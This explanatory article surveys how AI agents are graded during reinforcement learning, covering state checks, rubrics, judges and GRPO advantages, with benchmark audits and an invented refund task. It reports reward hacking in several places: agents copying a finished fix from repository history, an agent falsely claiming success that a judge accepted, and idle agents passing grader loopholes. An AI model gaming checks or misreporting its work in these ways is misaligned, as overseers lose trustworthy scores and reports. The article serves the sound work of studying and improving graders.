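# Programmatic checks, rubrics and human preference as ways to grade AI agents in training

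## What does a grader do when an AI agent is being trained?

Programmatic checks, rubrics and human preference are the three main ways to grade AI agents in training. An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It can open files, run code, query a database or send an email, and it chooses each step based on what the last one returned. Developers improve agents largely by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The agent attempts a task in a simulated workplace, a grader scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make it more likely to act as it did in high-scoring attempts. The score is the algorithm's only information about how good an attempt was, so training does not correct mistakes that the grader overlooks.

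Companies do most of this work in private. One of the fuller public accounts is *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, which Barber and Denain published in early 2026 in a newsletter of Epoch AI, a group that researches trends in AI. They interviewed 18 people from start-ups that build training environments, leading AI developers, and newer, smaller laboratories, nine in calls and nine by text or email. The interviewees are anonymous and some of them sell the environments they discuss, so their figures are best read as insiders' working beliefs.

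### Environment, task, trajectory and final state

An *environment* is the simulated setting in which an agent acts. One that Barber and Denain describe consists of a working clone of Excel, the files in it and the tools for using them. A *task* is an instruction to the agent together with the grader that scores the result. In their example, the instruction is to create a pivot table, a kind of summary table, showing revenue by region from a raw dataset, and the grader compares the output with a reference solution. An environment like this might support hundreds of tasks, while coding environments more often have just one.

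An agent working on the pivot table might open the workbook, read the column headings, build the table, notice that one region appears under two spellings, merge them and report that it has finished. The *trajectory* is the full record of that attempt: the messages, the tool calls, what the tools returned and the final answer. The *final state* is what the environment contains when the attempt ends, here the workbook with its new table and anything else the agent changed.

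An agent's trajectory may not match the final state. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes an agent that tells a customer their flight is booked, when the outcome depends on whether a reservation exists in the database. A grader may check the trajectory, the final state or both, and it can catch only the faults that show up in what it checks. Both can be large. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) collected 24 attempts at investment-banking tasks. The agents made about 25 tool calls per attempt and produced office files such as spreadsheets and slide decks.

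The vocabulary is not settled, and many sources write "verifier" for grader and "rollout" for attempt. *The ultimate guide to RL environments* (Kolavi, Tunstall and colleagues, 2026) builds the same environment in six software frameworks, which use several names for the scoring function. Two of them use the name "rubric", which elsewhere means a written list of criteria.

### How a score becomes learning

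The grader outputs a number called the *reward*. It is often 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, though some graders give fractions. A reward is hard to interpret on its own, because 0.6 may be poor on an easy task and very good on a hard one. A common training method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) addresses this by comparing attempts at the same task. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), and Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues used it to train their models in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026).

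Under GRPO the model attempts one task several times. The grader scores every attempt, and the algorithm then computes an *advantage* for each:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out the group's rewards are. A positive advantage makes that attempt's words and tool calls more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. In the basic version, every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a pass reinforces the attempt's detours and mistakes along with its useful steps.

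Suppose the agent makes eight attempts and two pass. The group mean is 2/8, or 0.25, so each passing attempt lies 0.75 above the mean and each failing attempt 0.25 below it. The standard deviation is the square root of (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8, which is about 0.433. A passing attempt therefore gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and a failing one gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. This standard deviation divides by the number of attempts, as in *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025). Some implementations, including *From Search to Signal* (2026), divide by one fewer, which shrinks every advantage in the group by the same proportion, here to +1.62 and −0.54.

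The same arithmetic for other numbers of passes gives the following:

| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score |

Training strongly reinforces a rare success. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attributes this to dividing by the standard deviation of the scores. When nearly all attempts get the same score, the standard deviation is small, so the advantages are larger.

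When every attempt in a group gets the same reward, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the rewards give no signal about which attempts to reinforce. Some versions of GRPO also penalise the model for drifting from its starting point, which can still change the model slightly but carries no information about the task. Such a group takes as much compute to run as a useful one, a problem that *ReToolSQL* (2026) reports from training agents to query databases. The usual remedy, from *DAPO* (2025), is to discard these groups and sample others until the batch is full.

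This is why developers care about task difficulty. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the agent to pass a task at least 2 or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, and one said a task might be dropped once the pass rate reaches around 70%. Group size also matters. If an agent passes 3% of the time, every attempt will fail in about 78% of groups of eight and about 14% of groups of 64. DeepSeekMath used 64 attempts per question, and Kolavi and colleagues give 4 to 16 as typical.

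A grader that gives partial credit produces fewer groups in which every attempt gets the same score, because it can separate a near miss from a hopeless attempt. But dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the size of the gap. If seven attempts score 0.50 and one scores 0.52, the last gets +2.65, the same as if it had passed and the others had failed. This helps if the 0.02 reflects a better attempt, because the agent learns something from a group that pass-or-fail scoring would have wasted, but if the 0.02 is grading noise, the agent gets a strong push in an arbitrary direction.

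### Training, benchmarks and two kinds of error

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for measuring and comparing models. Dücker and colleagues point out that the same environments are used for benchmarks and for training, and an employee of one environment start-up told Barber and Denain that requests for training outnumber requests for benchmarks by perhaps 10 or 20 to one. Benchmark scores go to people, who can read the odd-looking attempts, find the fault in the grader and publish a correction, whereas training scores are used to update the model. Training also produces too many scored answers for anyone to read through. The figures in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's account of its reasoning models, imply about 5.3 million in a single run.

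A *false positive* is a bad attempt that the grader passes. Barber and Denain mention coding agents that search a project's later history for the finished fix, and so pass the tests without solving the problem. A *false negative* is a good attempt that the grader fails. Anthropic describes a grader in the benchmark CORE-Bench that marked 96.12 as wrong because it required 96.124991…. Claude Opus 4.5's score on that benchmark rose from 42% to 95% after staff fixed this and other faults and ran the model in a less restrictive set-up.

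On a benchmark, one false positive among eight attempts raises the measured pass rate by 12.5 percentage points, but in training it reinforces bad behaviour. Suppose the grader wrongly passes one of the six bad attempts in the group above. That attempt and the two good ones each get +1.29, so the agent learns the bad behaviour as firmly as the good. If the grader instead fails one of the two good attempts, the other gets +2.65 and the rejected one gets −0.38, the same as the six bad ones. If it fails both, the group contributes nothing to the update. False negatives slow learning and can discourage sound methods, but training still rewards doing the task properly as long as other good attempts pass. A false positive that the agent can reproduce at will is more dangerous, because each repetition earns a reward and makes the next one more likely. This is the root cause of reward hacking, which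 means earning a high reward without doing what the task was meant to require.

### Three methods and where they came from

Human preference came first. In the early 2020s, chatbot developers paid people to compare a model's responses to the same prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contract workers compared the responses (*Structured Like a Language Model*, 2022), and OpenAI used their judgements to train a *reward model*, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. The reward model could then grade far more responses than the workers could read. For agents, the corresponding judgement is a *pairwise preference*, a choice of the better of two attempts at the same task.

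The next method was to have a program check the answer. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the final answer with the known one, and for a programming problem, it runs tests. Barber and Denain date the current wave of training to OpenAI's o1, a model that learned from both kinds of problem. In November 2024, *Tulu 3* (2024) named the approach "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". It kept the earlier training objective but replaced the reward model with a checking function. DeepSeek-R1 reports that accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during one such run. By December 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison (2025) quotes, was calling it the "de facto new major stage" of training. For an agent in a simulated workplace, the equivalent is a *state check*, which is code that tests the final state and requires no judgement at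 grading time.

Rubrics followed as developers turned to professional work, most of which has no answer key. A *rubric* is a list of written criteria for one task, usually weighted, and a *judge* (a language model or a person) marks each criterion as met or unmet. Brendan Foody, chief executive of the data vendor Mercor, compares it to the sheet a professor draws up for grading essays. In the Sequoia Capital talk *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, he says that around 2024 the market shifted from crowd workers picking the response they liked to lawyers, doctors and bankers writing tasks and criteria. Foody sells those experts' services, but the research paper *RubricHub* (2026) describes the same order of events, and Barber and Denain's interviewees also saw office work as a main area of growth.

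The newer methods have not replaced the older ones. Lambert notes that reasoning models still get a lot of training on human feedback, and DeepSeek-R1 used fixed rules for mathematics, code and logic but reward models for general requests. A single task often needs more than one method. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) calls long agent tasks "semi-verifiable" because code can check some of the requirements while others need judgement.

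### An invented example: the refund task

This invented case has requirements of both sorts. A customer of an online shop has placed two orders. The first, a lamp, arrived broken, and the customer wants a refund. The second has not shipped yet. The environment contains the shop's order database, a payment tool and an email account. The agent's instructions are to refund the lamp, change nothing else, and explain the refund to the customer.

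In attempt A, the agent refunds the lamp correctly and changes no other record. Its email is curt and falsely says the refund was made because the lamp was out of stock.

In attempt B, the agent also refunds the lamp correctly. It writes an excellent email that apologises, gives the true reason and explains when the money will arrive. But it also cancels the customer's second order.

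## How does a program check whether an agent did the task, and how often is it wrong?

Code can test two of the refund task's three instructions well: refund the lamp, and change nothing else. Both concern stored records, which a program can read directly. A state check for both instructions takes five steps.

1. The training software resets the environment to a fixed starting point, so that leftovers from earlier attempts cannot affect this one.
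2. It records the starting state, for example by copying the database. Here that is two orders, no refunds and no sent emails.
3. The agent works until it reports that it has finished or runs out of steps.
4. The grader compares the final state with the expected one.
5. It returns 1 if everything it compares matches and 0 if anything differs.

For step 4, the task's author has to specify the expected state in advance. One way is to write down the correct series of tool calls, run it on a fresh copy of the environment and save the result as a goal state. The other is to write assertions, which are statements that must be true at the end, such as "a refund exists for the lamp". A goal state covers every record by default, while assertions cover only what the author thought to include.

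*Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, a review on a personal website, describes database comparison as the main check used in training agents that use tools. AutoForge and AgentWorldModel, which generate training environments automatically, both rely on it.

### Why the check reads the state and not the agent's report

Training changes what an agent writes in its closing message, so if the grader trusted that message, the easiest way to earn a reward would be to claim success. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and then said it had succeeded. A language model judge accepted this claim and passed the attempt, but a program that looked for the filter would have found none.

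What appears on the screen can also be misleading. When a task in the web benchmark WebArena involves placing an order, the grader checks that the order exists in the site's back end, because, as Anthropic points out, a confirmation page doesn't prove that the order was placed. *AndroidWorld* (2024), a benchmark for agents that operate phones, adds that a check on stored files and database rows keeps working when an app's appearance changes, and that developers can reuse it across apps that store data in the same way.

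### How four benchmarks do it

τ-bench ("tau-bench") tests customer-service agents. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built an online shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow a written policy while it reads and changes a database. In one task the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If only one of these is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to know both amounts. The reward is

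r = r_action × r_output

where r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the goal database, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required text, here "54.04" and "41.64". Failing either part makes the reward 0. The agent can look up whatever it likes and phrase its messages freely, as long as the return of the bottle is the only change it makes.

This design needs tasks with exactly one correct outcome. Yao and colleagues revised the customers' instructions until they could find no ambiguity. They ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspected the ones it rarely or never passed. They concede that passing may be necessary but not sufficient for success. An agent could break the policy by issuing the return without asking the customer to confirm, and still produce the goal database. Later practice is even looser. According to *A Matter of TASTE*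 (2026), the main reward in most tasks leaves out the optional checks on messages and on individual actions. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), a successor, τ²-bench, adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer can also use tools, so the final state depends on both the agent and the customer.

In AppWorld, agents operate simulated everyday apps through programming interfaces, and tests grade them by checking what changed in the apps' databases. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) describes a task in which the agent must send payment requests to colleagues who have not paid their share of a dinner. The tests match each new request to an expected share. They also check which tables changed and whether the agent edited or deleted any existing request. As a result, many kinds of unwanted change fail the attempt even when the new requests are right.

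WebArena gives agents working copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and a map, and OSWorld gives them a whole desktop computer. Both use scripts to grade the agent's work. According to Anthropic, these scripts check web addresses, page contents and back-end records in WebArena, and files, application settings, databases and on-screen elements in OSWorld. WebArena also asks questions, and grades the answers by matching text or by asking a language model. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that τ-bench compares the whole database, while the scripts in OSWorld and WebArena check only the parts relevant to the task. An agent could therefore cause harm elsewhere in OSWorld or WebArena and still pass.

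### Grading the refund task twice

The same difference decides the outcome of the refund task. These are the records that matter:

| Record | Start | Expected | Attempt A | Attempt B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund for the lamp | none | one, for the full price | as expected | as expected |
| Second order | awaiting shipment | awaiting shipment | as expected | cancelled |
| Email to the customer | none | one, in any wording | one, with a false reason | one, with the true reason |

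A narrow check tests only the first row, so both attempts pass, and training reinforces B's cancellation along with its refund. A broader check compares every changed record with the expected changes, so it passes A and fails B.

Neither check detects A's false explanation. The person writing the check cannot list every acceptable email, so the comparison has to allow any wording. Requiring certain text, as τ-bench does, works when the email must state an amount of money, but works badly when it must give a reason. If the grader requires the word "broken", it fails an honest email that says the lamp "arrived damaged" and passes one that says the lamp "was not broken". The broader check therefore gives A the full reward and B nothing, although B's email was much better.

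### Bad attempts that pass

In computer science, the *postcondition* is the requirement that the requested change happens, and the *frame condition* is the requirement that everything else stays the same. Abrich tested both conditions in AppWorld and WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks in the business software ServiceNow. Abrich took each benchmark's own correct solution, planted one error in it, ran the edited version, inspected the stored data to see what had happened, and then ran the grader.

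The graders checked the postcondition well. AppWorld's grader rejected all 168 runs with missing or wrong work, and WorkArena's rejected 84 of 93. The nine it accepted were harmless, because the field Abrich left out already held the right value by default.

AppWorld's tests missed some unrequested changes. Abrich repeated the last change of the correct solution in 48 tasks, which came from 16 templates with three variants each. The repeat added nothing to the database in 11 templates. In the other five it added a duplicate, which the tests rejected in three templates and passed in two. One of those two was the dinner task, where a colleague receives the same payment request twice. The tests match requests to colleagues but don't count them. When Abrich added an assertion about the number of new records to each of the two templates, the tests rejected all six duplicates and still passed the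 correct runs.

WorkArena has a safeguard against agents changing fields outside the task, but it often fails. A script in the web page sets a flag when the agent changes such a field. Submitting the form then loads a new page, which usually clears the flag. When the grader ran only once, after submission, it passed all 36 valid runs in which Abrich had filled an extra field. When it ran after every field entry, it caught many of these changes, but it still passed all eight runs in which the extra field was filled last and was a text box or a link to another record.

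Abrich designed the errors after reading the graders' code, so these counts show that the gaps exist but not how often agents make such errors. Abrich also heads a company whose software checks the effects of automated actions. Agents do make the dinner-task mistake unprompted. In AppWorld's published runs, 29 of the 249 that created a payment request repeated the call. All 29 failed, nine of them partly because those tasks had a test that counted the requests. Three published training methods use a set of tasks that includes the dinner task, and each would give the full reward to a run with a duplicate request. A single request would earn just as much, so the reward would neither encourage nor discourage duplicates.

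Abrich cites two other audits with similar results. Sun (2026) took correct final states from three benchmarks and made 110 harmful changes to them. The official graders rejected 100, and the ten they missed were all unrequested changes. Gao and Zhou (2026) re-examined 220 AppWorld runs that had been graded as passes and found the evidence consistent with every pass, though they did not look for changes outside the task.

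An agent can also pass by doing nothing. Zhu and colleagues audited ten benchmarks and found flaws in how seven of them grade results. In some τ-bench tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should look up the booking and refuse. The correct final database is then the same as the starting one. An agent that ended every conversation immediately passed 38% of the airline tasks (about 19 of 50) and 6% of the retail tasks (about 7 of 115). Yao and colleagues had measured a pass rate of about 35% on the airline tasks for an agent built on GPT-4o. An agent that pasted all the data into its replies did slightly better than the idle one, passing 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, because its replies included the text the grader searched for.

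Training on the full set would not produce an agent that does nothing, because such an agent fails the other 62% of airline tasks. But on the forbidden requests, staying silent gets the same reward as a well-explained refusal, so training gives the agent no reason to check the policy or tell the customer anything. A grader could partly fix this by also requiring evidence that the agent looked up the booking. Anthropic recommends including both cases where an action is right and cases where it is wrong, since tests with only one kind push an agent to act too often or too rarely.

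WebArena's scores were 1.4% to 5.2% too high, and the faults that Zhu and colleagues identify in the benchmark are in how it grades written answers. For one question about travel time, the correct answer was 63 minutes, but the language model acting as judge accepted an answer with two figures that add up to 53.

### Good attempts that fail

Checking against a fixed expected state also fails good outcomes that the test's author did not foresee. Anthropic reports that in a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and used it to get the customer a better result than the expected one, and the grader failed it. Anthropic counts this as a fault in the test, though an airline might prefer agents that do not look for loopholes. In that case the grader was right, and the fault was in the policy, which did not express what the airline wanted.

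AgentRewardBench is the best source on how often programmatic checks are wrong. Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 attempts at 351 tasks from five web benchmarks, by agents built on four models, and six experts labelled the attempts as successes or failures. A second expert labelled a subset and agreed with the first on 89.3% of it, so the labels themselves contain some error. The benchmarks' own rule-based graders had a *precision* of 83.8%, meaning that the experts also called that share of the passed attempts successful. Their *recall* was only 55.9%, meaning that they rejected 44% of the attempts the experts called successful.

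At these rates, if agents make 1,000 attempts and 300 are good, the rules pass about 168 of the good attempts and 32 of the 700 bad ones. They fail 44% of the good attempts and pass under 5% of the bad. Of the 800 attempts they fail, 132 are good, so about 17% of the fail verdicts are wrong. Dong and colleagues (2026), whom Abrich cites, checked 150 fail verdicts from five computer-use benchmarks and found a similar share, 15.3%, were wrong. The match depends on the assumed 300 good attempts, but it shows that 44% and 15.3% can describe the same graders, because the first is a share of good attempts and the second is a share of fail verdicts.

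The overall figures hide large differences between benchmarks, which *An Illusion of Progress* (2025) lists:

| Benchmark | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| WorkArena (basic office tasks) | 100% | 91.9% |
| VisualWebArena (web tasks with images) | 85.2% | 58.2% |
| WebArena | 79.0% | 53.8% |
| WorkArena++ (longer office tasks) | 83.3% | 38.5% |
| AssistantBench (questions on the live web) | 25.0% | 12.5% |

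WorkArena's grader was almost always right, but it was tested on only 18 simple tasks. Some of the errors elsewhere come from comparing text. One WebArena task asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent gave the right answer in a full sentence, but failed because the grader accepted only the words "Acadia National Park". Such errors lower the overall recall, so comparing stored records probably fails good work less often than that recall implies. Recall also seems to fall with task length, since it was less than half as high on the longer office tasks as on the basic ones.

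The errors affected some agents more than others. On WebArena, the experts put GPT-4o's success rate at 42.3% and the open model Qwen2.5-VL's at 33.3%, but under the rules the rates were 25.6% and 29.5%, which reversed their ranking. Training with a grader that penalises one style of answer more than another would push the agent towards the style the grader accepts.

A check can also break after it is written. Some OSWorld tasks use live websites, and their checking scripts look for particular elements in a page's code. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks no longer worked because the sites had changed, which lowered one leading agent's measured success rate on those tasks by 28 percentage points. They recommend freezing the environment when the benchmark is released, by replacing live sites with fixed copies.

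### Partial credit from the separate assertions

Most of these checks consist of several assertions, and a single pass-or-fail mark doesn't show which ones passed. The simplest way to use that information is to set the reward to the fraction of assertions that passed. Abrich mentions that one AppWorld training method, Entropy-Preserving RL, does this, while another, CANOPY, gives a reward only when every test passes.

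Suppose the check in the refund task has three assertions: the lamp has a refund, no other order or payment has changed, and the customer has received an email. Attempt B satisfies two of them and scores 2/3. An agent that does nothing scores 1/3, because it satisfies the second assertion. If a group of eight contains four attempts like B and four idle ones, pass-or-fail scoring gives eight zeros and no training signal. With fractional scoring, each attempt like B gets an advantage of +1.00 and each idle one gets −1.00. This usefully teaches the agent to act, but it also teaches it to cancel the second order, because every step in an attempt gets the same advantage. A third method, ProCredit, deals with the credit for doing nothing by adding a bonus based only on tests that failed at the start.

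Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VICT*, use the assertions differently. Their method (Verifier-Instrumented Credit Tracing) keeps the original reward for the whole attempt and adds a correction for individual actions. First, engineers divide the grader into separate assertions and a rule for combining them. They confirm that this version reproduces the original scores, including on attempts that they have deliberately altered. During training, software links an action to an assertion if the log shows that the action changed the relevant record, revealed the relevant information, finalised the result or broke a rule. It then looks for a small set of assertions that decided the score. In a better-than-average attempt, these are the ones whose failure would have lowered the score, and in a worse-than-average attempt, the ones whose repair would have raised it. Actions linked to that set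 receive the correction:

A_final = A_base + λ × clip(A_VICT, −c, c)

A_base is the attempt's ordinary GRPO advantage, and A_VICT is the action's own credit or blame. The clip function keeps A_VICT between −c and c, and λ sets its weight. An action with no link to a deciding assertion keeps its ordinary advantage.

In one of their examples, a customer wants a tuxedo shirt in a certain colour and size. The agent selects the right colour and size but buys a T-shirt. Even if the attempt scores below average, VICT can credit the two selections and penalise the purchase. In attempt B, it could penalise the cancellation without discouraging the refund.

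Li and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B, on household tasks described in text (ALFWorld) and on simulated shopping (WebShop). The success rates are averages over repeated runs:

| Training signal | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| One score for the whole attempt (GRPO) | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| Direct reward for each assertion | 88.6% | 78.2% |
| VICT | 93.7% | 83.6% |
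| VICT with its links shuffled at random | 79.4% | 67.3% |

Rewarding the assertions directly, which is the closest of these to simple partial credit, gave about two-thirds of VICT's improvement. Tracing credit to particular actions accounts for the rest, and the shuffled version shows that the links must be correct. On τ-bench, with a different model, VICT reached 56.6% on retail tasks and 45.1% on airline tasks, compared with 39.1% and 36.0% for GRPO. The best competing method reached 51.3% and 40.0%. Li and colleagues treat this comparison as supplementary.

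Adding VICT to each environment took 118 to 238 lines of code and 6.5 to 11.5 hours of work, and training on the two main benchmarks took 12 to 17% longer. VICT makes no correction when every attempt in a group has the same score, so it provides no training signal when all attempts fail outright, whereas fractional rewards sometimes can. It also has to reproduce the original grader's verdicts, including the wrong ones. If no assertion checks whether the email in the refund task is true, VICT has nothing to trace back to attempt A's false explanation.

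## How does a rubric grade an agent, and how accurately can a model apply it?

No state check in the refund example could detect that attempt A's email gave a false reason, because the check had to allow any wording. A rubric can include the criterion "the email gives the true reason for the refund" and leave a judge to decide whether the email meets it. Rubrics can therefore be used to grade work that code cannot assess, but they add two sources of error. The people who write the rubric may choose the wrong criteria or weights, and the judge may misapply the criteria even when they are good.

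### How experts write a rubric

*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed account of the work involved. The benchmark has 100 tasks of the kind that senior investment bankers give to junior ones, such as building a valuation model in Excel or a client presentation in PowerPoint. The average task takes a banker five hours. The data company Handshake AI recruited 172 bankers to create the tasks, and they spent more than 5,700 hours on them. Each task went through four steps.

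1. A banker writes a request based on a job they once did, then does the work to produce a model answer.
2. An AI agent attempts the same task. The banker compares its files with the model answer and writes criteria that would separate good work from bad.
3. A second banker reviews everything and sends it back until both are satisfied.
4. Two more bankers accept or reject the result.

Each criterion has a weight of 1 (nice to have), 3 (minor), 5 (major) or 10 (critical). Many criteria state the expected answer, so the judge doesn't have to work it out. For example, one requires first-year earnings per share after a merger to be within five cents of $2.70. Reviewers check that each criterion is unambiguous, tests one thing and does not repeat another.

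In early trials, the bankers pointed out very different flaws in the same files and wrote inconsistent rubrics for similar tasks. Lau and colleagues then gave them criteria drafted by a language model to adapt, templates with blanks for the key figures, and target weights for each category, with the highest for technical correctness. The finished rubrics average 150 criteria each.

Other developers keep rubrics short. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) presents 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law from the data vendor Mercor. Its rubrics list only essential criteria, about four on average, and an attempt must meet all of them to pass. To test the tasks, experts who had not worked on them did 96 from scratch, which revealed minor problems in about 10% of those. The bankers who advised on BankerToolBench thought that incomplete rubrics in earlier benchmarks, including APEX-Agents,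 could give high scores to unusable work. This criticism comes from a competitor, since Handshake AI and Mercor both recruit professionals to write such tasks.

A long rubric can still test the wrong things. In *Your Rubric Was Written by Someone Who Has Never Done the Job*, Auriel criticizes rubrics written by engineers who have spent an afternoon reading about a field. For a legal contract, such an engineer would check whether the document has the expected sections, whereas a senior lawyer would check whether the clause limiting liability is enforceable. An agent trained on the engineer's rubric learns to produce contracts that look right only to people who don't know the law. This is one practitioner's opinion, not backed by measurements.

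### From verdicts to a reward

Once the judge has marked every criterion, a formula turns the verdicts into a reward. Criteria with positive weights describe things the agent should do, and those with negative weights describe things it should avoid. A common formula is

R = (sum of w for positive criteria met + sum of |w| for negative criteria avoided) / (sum of |w| for all criteria)

where w is a criterion's weight and |w| is the weight without its minus sign. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, get the same result by phrasing each negative criterion as something to achieve, such as "the response avoids misinformation".

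Here is a possible rubric for the refund task, with the points each attempt earns:

| Criterion | Weight | Attempt A | Attempt B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp's refund is correct | +5 | 5 | 5 |
| The email gives the true reason | +3 | 0 | 3 |
| The email is courteous | +2 | 0 | 2 |
| The agent changed another order | −4 | 4 (avoided) | 0 |
| Total out of 14 | | 9 | 10 |
| Reward | | 0.64 | 0.71 |

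Attempt B scores higher, although it cancelled an order that the customer wanted. If the agent's training group contained just these two attempts, GRPO would reinforce B, including the cancellation, and discourage A. The rubric's weights cause this error, and a better judge would not fix it because every verdict in the table is already correct.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives another common formula. It subtracts the weights of any violations from the weights of the positive criteria met, divides by the total positive weight, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A then scores 5/10 and B scores (10 − 4)/10, so B still scores higher. Unless a score is changed by the limits, the two formulas rank attempts at a task in the same order. They also produce the same GRPO advantages, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its spread. The limits can hide differences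 between very bad attempts. An agent that only cancels the second order would score −0.4, which the formula raises to 0, the same score as for doing nothing. The first formula separates the two, giving 0 for the cancellation and 4/14, or 0.29, for doing nothing.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* points out that any weighted sum lets an attempt make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. On BankerToolBench, GPT-5.4, the best of the nine models that Lau and colleagues tested, met slightly more than half of the criteria but met every critical criterion in only 2% of tasks. Bankers rated a set of the models' outputs and judged none ready to send to a client.

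One remedy is to increase the penalty. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) has a judge model raise the weights of negative criteria, because the penalty for a violation should be at least as large as the points an attempt could gain from the criteria that the negative criterion guards. In the refund task, the two email criteria total 5 points, so a penalty of 4 is too small. At −5 the attempts tie, and at −6 attempt A wins by 11/16 to 10/16. A stricter remedy is a gate, a condition that sets the reward to zero if it isn't met. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking workflows, combines weighted criteria with mandatory gates.

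### Training on rubrics, and the harm done by poor ones

Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI, a data company, tested whether rubrics make good rewards by training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to answer questions in medicine and science. A stronger model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each question, based on a reference answer. Qwen2.5-7B wrote 16 answers per question under GRPO, and GPT-4o-mini judged them.

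In the best version, the judge read the criteria and gave one overall rating. Compared with training on a plain rating from 1 to 10, this produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. It also worked slightly better than adding up separate verdicts with fixed weights. Using the same generic criteria for every question worked less well than writing criteria for each one.

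A smaller experiment, with 3,500 training questions from HealthBench, compared ways of producing the rubric:

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 10, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating from 1 to 10, compared with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

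Much of the improvement comes from the reference answer, which raises the score by almost 8 points without any rubric. Turning that answer into criteria adds about 4 more. Rubrics written by a model that had a reference answer performed about as well as rubrics written by people, which matters for cost. In another comparison, leaving out the negative criteria did not change the score. Gunjal and colleagues suggest this is because the model writing the rubrics could not predict which mistakes to guard against.

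GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in both training and the HealthBench test, so some of the HealthBench gain may come from learning to write answers that this judge scores highly. This is less of a concern for the GPQA-Diamond gain, because those questions have fixed answers. The experiments covered only written answers, with no tools or environment.

In a small test, Lau and colleagues used a variant of GRPO to train two Qwen 3 models as agents on 80 BankerToolBench tasks, with the rubric score as the only reward. On the other 20 tasks, the average score rose from 0.01 to 0.13 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.03 to 0.12 for the 32-billion-parameter model. Rubric rewards can therefore somewhat improve agents' performance on long office tasks, though both models started near zero and still performed poorly.

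Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, examined what a bad rubric does to a judge. Their judges, two models with 8 billion parameters, had to pick the better of two written answers when the worse one had the more attractive style. The judges' base models also wrote the rubrics. GPT-5 rated the rubrics' quality, and the researchers compared the judges' accuracy on 300 pairs that had both a good and a bad rubric:

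| Rubric given to the judge | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Chosen at random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| High quality | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Low quality | 39.6% | 49.3% |

Guessing would give 50%, so with a poor rubric one judge did worse than chance and the other did about as well as chance. The comparison probably overstates the effect, because GPT-5 rated a rubric partly on how well it separated the right answer from the wrong one, so a rubric that pointed to the wrong answer would count as low quality by definition. But the results show that judges follow a rubric even when it misleads them. To address this, Kawabata and Sugawara train the judge to assess the rubric first and ignore it if it seems misleading, which raised accuracy by up to 6.5 percentage points on one benchmark.

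### What the judge can inspect

A judge can apply a criterion only if it has the relevant evidence. In attempt B, the email doesn't mention the second order, so a judge that reads only the email cannot detect that the agent cancelled it. Designers of judges have taken three main approaches to this problem.

A **text-only judge** reads the text that the designer puts in its prompt and cannot look anything up. That text may be just the agent's final response or may include the whole trajectory. AutoRubric works this way, with a separate call to a language model for each criterion.

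**Before-and-after snapshot.** Archipelago, which Vidgen and colleagues released with APEX-Agents, compares the environment's files before and after the attempt. It extracts the text of changed documents and gives the changes to a judge along with the agent's output, but not the trajectory. In the refund task, the judge would see the cancellation if the snapshot included the order database.

**Live environment.** An agentic judge has its own tools and decides what to look at for each criterion. Gandalf, the grader that Handshake AI built for BankerToolBench, examines a copy of the agent's files after the agent has finished. It can open a spreadsheet in its original format, run code to recalculate a total and query the same data services as the agent, but it cannot alter the agent's work. It returns a verdict for each criterion, with reasons and evidence.

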